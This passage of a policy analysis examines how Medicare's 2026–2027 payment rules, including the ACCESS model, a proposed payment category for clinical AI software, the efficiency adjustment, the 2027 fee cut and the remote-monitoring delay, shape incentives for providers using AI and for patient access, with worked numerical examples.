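| Muscle and joint pain | $180 | None | A set improvement on a questionnaire about pain or function |
| Depression and anxiety | $180 | $90 | For patients who start with a score of 10 or more, a drop of 5 points for depression and 4 for anxiety |

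In the early heart and kidney group, Medicare pays up to $288 of the $360. The patient owes the other $72, though an organization may waive this share for all its patients. CMS pays half of Medicare's share at $24 a month over the first six months and withholds the other $144 until after the year ends. An organization can earn the full amount if at least half of its patients meet every target that applies to them. If fewer do, CMS reduces the payment.

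An organization with 1,000 such patients would therefore receive $144,000 from Medicare during the year and have another $144,000 at risk. It earns nothing more for extra calls or visits. The $288 per patient is about what Medicare pays for three level 3 visits, so an organization that relies on doctors' appointments would soon spend it. One that uses software for most of the routine contact could keep more of the money, as long as half its patients reached their targets. The organization also gains nothing by ordering unnecessary drugs or tests, because only unaffiliated companies can bill Medicare for those it orders.

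Better results increase an organization's pay only until 50% of its patients succeed, so one with an 80% success rate earns no more than one with a 50% rate. However, CMS plans to publish each organization's results, adjusted for how sick its patients are.

### Which patients are worth enrolling

CMS measures improvement from each patient's starting point so that organizations have less reason to avoid people who are far from the target. A patient whose systolic blood pressure falls from 160 to 145 counts as a success, even though the clinical goal is still below 130. The final terms are stricter than an earlier example on the ACCESS model's webpage, which was a drop of 10 points, according to the AMA's *New voluntary CMS pay model encourages use of health tech*.

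Patients just above the target are still the easiest to succeed with. A person who starts at 132 needs to drop only three points. Some will drop that much without treatment, because blood pressure varies from day to day and a lower reading often follows an unusually high first one.

Patients with several conditions are less likely to count as successes because they must meet every target. Suppose an organization meets each target for 80% of patients, and meeting one target doesn't affect the others. Then 80% of patients with one target count as successes, but only 41% of patients with four targets do (0.8⁴), and the payment is the same for both groups. The real gap is probably smaller, since losing weight can also lower blood pressure.

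Patients who lose contact with the organization count as failures too. CMS set the threshold at 50% partly to allow for this, but an organization still has a reason to prefer people with a steady address and a working phone, which people who lack care may be the least likely to have.

CMS also reduces an organization's payments if its patients get too many substitute services from other providers, such as a new psychiatric evaluation for someone the organization is already treating for depression. This discourages organizations from collecting the payment while others provide the care. But CMS generally counts only care that another provider newly starts for the same condition. A patient's regular doctor can usually keep billing for follow-up visits, so Medicare could pay for the organization's service on top of those visits.

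The higher first-year payment gives organizations some reason to reach new patients. They receive it only for people who miss at least one target and whom they haven't treated for those conditions in the past two years. But the payment is the same for a patient who already sees a doctor four times a year as for one who has had no care at all. For rural patients with heart, kidney or metabolic conditions, CMS adds $15 (about 4%) in the first year to help pay for supplying devices.

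No enrollment figures appear to be public yet. Organizations can start submitting some final measurements in early 2027, but results for the first patients aren't all due until that September.

CMS is also offering standard contracts, billing codes and reporting tools to private insurers and Medicaid programs that want to pay the same way. If enough of them adopted this approach, a practice could organize its care around these payments.

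### Paying for each use of the software

Medicare already pays for some AI, such as the autonomous eye exam, each time a provider uses it. The AMA, which maintains the procedure codes, has proposed a new set, called CMAA, for algorithmic analyses. New codes wouldn't guarantee payment, as radiologists have seen with their many denied AI claims.

Medicare sorts hospital outpatient services into groups and sets a price for each group. It designed this system around physical resources such as supplies and equipment, according to Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. The system fits software badly because each extra use costs very little.

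In July 2026, CMS proposed a category called "Software as a Medical Service" for clinical software that analyzes a patient's data and produces a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation. The proposal lists 36 billing codes, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). CMS would move 21 of them into payment groups for new technology, at prices close to their 2026 rates. Reed Smith describes the arrangement as an interim policy while CMS works toward a consistent method.

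Under the proposal, Medicare would pay hospitals separately for the software, which would give them a reason to use it more. For example, if Medicare paid $200 for an AI analysis of a scan and the software company charged $150, the hospital would gain $50 each time it ran the software, even if the result changed nothing for the patient. The company would have a reason to set its price just below Medicare's payment.

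If Medicare instead paid $300 for the scan with or without AI, each analysis would cost the hospital $150. The hospital would have a reason to use the software only when it saved that much in staff time or improved care enough to justify the expense. A single price discourages waste, but it could keep a useful tool out of hospitals that can't afford it. Neither method pays more for an analysis that leads to earlier treatment.

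CMS issued the final outpatient rule on November 3. According to Muoio (2026), it kept milder versions of the changes hospitals had most opposed. Those changes concerned drug discounts and payments to hospital-owned clinics, so they don't show whether CMS adopted its July plan for software. The July terms are therefore evidence only of what CMS wanted to do, and hospitals may earn different amounts in 2027.

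### Who keeps the savings when fees fall

When AI makes a service cheaper to provide and Medicare's price stays the same, the provider keeps the savings. In 2026, CMS introduced an "efficiency adjustment" to recover such savings, whether or not they come from AI. CMS assumes that doctors become faster at many procedures and readings over time, so it lowers the clinician-work portion of the RVUs for those services by 2.5%. Office visits and other services that Medicare prices by time are exempt.

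The adjustment therefore slightly lowers what a radiologist is paid per X-ray report, whether or not the radiologist uses AI to draft it. It doesn't affect a family doctor whose AI scribe saves time on office visits. The American Society of Hematology points out that the adjustment put downward pressure on doctors' pay even though Congress raised Medicare's dollar rate by 2.5% that year.

By law, changes in RVUs can raise or lower total Medicare spending by no more than $20 million, as Kent explains in *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*. CMS offsets larger changes by adjusting the dollar rate for every service. Most of the money saved by a cut to X-ray readings therefore goes to slightly higher fees for other services rather than back to taxpayers.

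The 2027 fee cut saves Medicare money if the number of services stays the same, but fees are falling mainly because a one-year raise ended, not because of AI. CMS proposed a rate of $32.84 in July. The final rate is $32.63 because the offset for changes in relative value units (RVUs) went from a 0.53% increase to a 0.12% cut.

A lower fee can either pass on AI's savings or encourage more volume. Suppose a practice performs 10,000 scans a year for a fee of $100 each. A scan costs $90 to provide without AI and $85 with it. Medicare then lowers the fee by 2.5% and doesn't raise other fees to compensate.

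| Situation | Scans | Medicare and patients pay | Practice keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, old fee | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| AI, old fee | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $150,000 |
| AI, lower fee | 10,000 | $975,000 | $125,000 |
| AI, lower fee, more scans | 12,000 | $1,170,000 | $150,000 |
| No AI, lower fee | 10,000 | $975,000 | $75,000 |

If the number of scans stays the same, Medicare and its patients get half of the $50,000 that AI saves. If the practice adds 2,000 scans to recover its lost income, total spending is $170,000 higher than under the old arrangement. Total spending rises if the number of scans grows by more than about 2.6%.

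Even after the cut, the practice has a reason to do more scans, because it keeps $12.50 per scan instead of the $10 it kept before AI. But the best evidence on fees suggests that cutting them usually reduces care, so few practices would recover the whole loss by scanning more. Extra scans would improve access if patients had been waiting for them. A practice without AI keeps a quarter less per scan than it used to, which could lead a small clinic to buy the software or see fewer Medicare patients.

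The 2027 cut puts similar pressure on ordinary practices. A practice that received $500,000 from Medicare in 2026 would lose about $11,560. It could make up that revenue by adding about 124 level 3 visits or by billing about 290 existing visits at level 4 instead of level 3.

### Other changes in the 2027 physician rule

From 2027, when a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, Medicare will pay 20% less for the cheaper of the two. CMS says this avoids paying twice for overlapping work. It had proposed a 50% cut, according to Kent.

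A practice could avoid the loss by scheduling the procedure for another day. This would save it $18.60 if the visit is the cheaper service and is billed at level 3. The patient would have to make a second trip and would take an appointment that someone else could have used.

CMS is also introducing dedicated billing for shared medical appointments, in which a clinician sees several patients together. If six people with diabetes attend a 90-minute session, the clinician spends an average of 15 minutes per patient, while each patient gets the full 90 minutes of care. These appointments could shorten a waiting list without AI, though they can't replace a private examination.

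Starting April 1, 2027, the rule also lets ACOs with CMS approval reduce or eliminate their patients' share of the cost of many services. A patient who has met the deductible would save up to $18.60 on a level 3 visit. CMS is also increasing the share of savings that eligible ACOs can keep, which gives them more reason to use AI that prevents expensive care.

### Remote monitoring until 2029

In remote patient monitoring, a device at home sends readings such as blood pressure to a clinician. Some practices hire outside companies to run the service. CMS had proposed to stop paying for monitoring by these companies starting January 1, 2027, but postponed the change to January 1, 2029, after the virtual care industry objected, according to *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026). Industry lobbyists want to use the delay to find a way to keep the payments while reducing the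 potential for fraud.

Medicare pays for the monitoring itself, so a practice and its contractor earn more by enrolling more patients and keeping them enrolled, even if nobody's blood pressure improves. The ACCESS model can pay for similar care but puts half of Medicare's share at risk, so until 2029, companies that expect to miss its targets have a reason to stay with ordinary monitoring. That could make the model's early results look better than those of the industry as a whole.

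Ending the payments would stop contractors from earning money by signing up patients who don't need monitoring. It could also end the service for people whose local practice is too small to run it without outside help. The delay protects people who rely on these small practices, but contractors will still have an incentive to enroll too many patients for two more years.

### Which measures reward access

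The table rates each measure by what it pays for. A measure that doesn't directly reward access can still improve it, for example if software that earns a separate fee finds disease earlier.

| Measure | Pays more for a shorter wait? | Pays more for reaching someone without care? | Makes care cheaper for patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS model | No | Partly, through the higher rate for an organization's new patients | Yes, if the organization waives the patient's share |
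| Separate payment for AI software (proposed) | No | No | No |
| Efficiency adjustment | No | No | Slightly for some services, but others cost more |
| 2027 fee cut | No | No | Slightly |
| Lower patient costs in ACOs | No | No | Yes, where the ACO offers it |
| Remote monitoring payment | No | No, any eligible patient counts | No |

The ACCESS model comes closest to rewarding access, but its higher rate is for patients who are new to the organization, whether or not they lacked care before. CMS could use its own claims to identify those who did. For instance, a patient with high blood pressure who had no visit for it in the previous two years probably wasn't getting treatment. CMS could pay more for those patients than for people who switched from another provider.

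Short waits would be harder to reward, because a claim records when a visit took place but not when the patient asked for it. CMS would need practices to report their next open appointment for a new patient and would have to check those reports, since a practice could hold a few early slots open just to improve its figures.

CMS has an opportunity to consider such changes because its July proposal on doctors' fees asked for comments, due September 14, on redesigning payment for primary care (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The request doesn't itself change any payment. But if CMS moves primary care toward a monthly payment per patient, practices will be able to keep the savings from AI without seeing new patients, unless part of the payment depends on taking patients from the waiting list.
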